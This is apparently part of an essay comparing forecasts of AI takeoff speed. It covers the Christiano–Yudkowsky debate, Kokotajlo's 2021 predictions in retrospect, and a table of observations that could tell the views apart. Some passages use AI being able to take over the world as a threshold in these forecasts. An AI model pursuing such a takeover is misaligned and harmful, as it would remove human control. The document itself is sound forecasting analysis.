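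Alexander's estimates illustrate how a long adoption lag could coexist with steady AI progress. On Astral Codex Ten, he gives a median of ten years from when AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them. From the same starting point, his median for AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields is four years. By his estimates, superhuman AI will therefore probably arrive while businesses are still adopting human-level AI.

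### Retrospectives

Kokotajlo's forecast was unusually specific. In August 2021, a month before Christiano and Yudkowsky argued on Discord, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story that described the coming years one by one. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed him about how the forecast had turned out.

Kokotajlo had written that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, and that AI would not yet be adding to GDP growth. He told Collier that users already numbered in the billions, so he had if anything slightly underestimated AI's spread. His main error about the physical economy was expecting new chip factories too soon. He had also feared much more AI propaganda than he thinks has appeared.

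Kokotajlo's prediction about GDP was roughly right for the use of AI, though building data centres has raised growth. He says he kept asking what the obvious next step would be with the technology already available, and he had no special theory of regulation behind the prediction. It was therefore possible in 2021 to foresee very wide use alongside ordinary output without accepting all of Yudkowsky's argument, and Kokotajlo did so while also expecting rapid progress in AI.

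In later forum discussions, people who had followed the original debate disagreed about which side the record favoured. One called it a win for Yudkowsky because the models had so little economic effect despite being so clever and easy to buy. A critic replied that AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4 percent of US GDP and had been tripling every year, much more than Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply.

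The same critic thought Christiano had been too optimistic in expecting AI to earn more than $10 trillion a year before it could easily take over the world, but still expected more than $1 trillion. In orders of magnitude, that is closer to Christiano's figure than to anything Yudkowsky had suggested. Another commenter thought Christiano was slightly ahead because he had expected more investment, more revenue and smoother progress in coding, but judged Yudkowsky the better forecaster on the Olympiad.

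These people mostly agree about the facts, but they disagree because they compare the economic effect of AI with different things. The effect looks small compared with what AI can do, which favours Yudkowsky, but large compared with what each man would probably have guessed in 2021 about AI revenue in the mid-2020s, which favours Christiano. Both men's forecasts were about the whole economy, so neither comparison can replace the test that Christiano proposed.

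People also disagree about when a jump in AI's abilities should have shown up. Those abilities have so far improved fairly smoothly, which mildly surprised one commenter who expects a fast takeoff. But the commenter said the jump was only supposed to come once AI could do AI research by itself, and was willing to bet at 2:1 that Christiano's central predictions would turn out false.

### Observations that would separate the views

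In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen proposes dropping the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff. He considers Christiano's four-year test arbitrary, and prefers to ask how much time will pass between milestones such as automating coding, automating all AI research and automating nearly the whole economy. One commenter objected that whether progress will be smooth or sudden has been one of the main disagreements in AI safety for about ten years, and that replacing dates with milestones would obscure it. But milestones are easier to observe, and we could learn a good deal about friction from the gaps between them.

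The predictions in the table are partly inferred from what each side has argued.

| Observation | Gradualist forecast | Friction forecast | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy the same kind of system with each new generation of models | Keeps shrinking | Stops shrinking once only approvals and institutions are left | Shrinks slowly, because people and organisations set the pace |
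| Use in medicine, construction and transport while the rules stay the same | Grows substantially | Stays small | Grows slowly |
| AI revenue before AI can take over the world | Many trillions of dollars a year | Far less | No takeover to measure it against |
| Time between automating AI research and automating most of the economy | Short, with growth already well above trend | Ordinary growth until an abrupt end | Decades |

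Deployment time is the most useful of these because researchers could get an answer from it well before AGI. If they followed insurance claims projects through several generations of models, they would have to compare insurers of similar size and separate those new to AI from experienced ones.

They would also need to time the technical work separately from the approvals. A hypothetical project might take 12 months of technical work followed by 6 months of legal and regulatory review. If each generation of models halved the technical work but didn't shorten the review, the total would fall from 18 months to 12, then 9, then 7.5. The first few results would appear to support Christiano's forecast, but the total could never fall below six months.

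Ali Merali has already run a small study of this kind on individual workers, which Zvi describes in *AI #151*. Consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks with AI, and each year of progress in the models cut the time they needed by 8 percent. The gains came mostly from tasks that did not involve AI agents. Merali's method could be extended to whole projects, where it would also measure delays caused by contracts, security reviews and old databases.

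Merali projected from these results that better models could raise US productivity by about 20 percent over ten years. That is a little under 2 percent a year, about a tenth of the annual growth that a four-year doubling requires. If the projection is right, steady improvement like today's would not be enough to pass Christiano's test.

An AI that could install itself would be a harder test of whether friction lasts. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AGI could do the work of the IT department, security experts and software specialists a company now needs, and could plan staff training. The AI might start connecting itself to a firm's systems the day after the firm signed a contract. If vendors began to sell something like this, and small firms without technical staff quickly used AI as heavily as large ones, much of the present lag would turn out to have come from the limits of today's AI.

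Alexander considers regulation the strongest reason to expect a long delay, but he notes that it has held up Waymo, the self-driving car company, by only about five years. He also expects AI to win approval for regulated jobs by first doing well in jobs that need no government approval. The forecast that friction will slow deployment would look much weaker if regulators in medicine or construction started to approve AI quickly because of its success elsewhere. If AI became excellent at such work and the rules still kept it out for years, that forecast would look stronger.

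None of this would do much to separate Yudkowsky's forecast from Narayanan and Kapoor's, because they all expect similar delays. The best place to look for a difference is inside the AI companies, which need few outside approvals and where Davidson expects the shortest lags. If AI takes over nearly all AI research but models keep improving at their usual pace, because experiments, chips or data hold them back, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor. If progress becomes several times faster while most other businesses change little, that would favour Yudkowsky.
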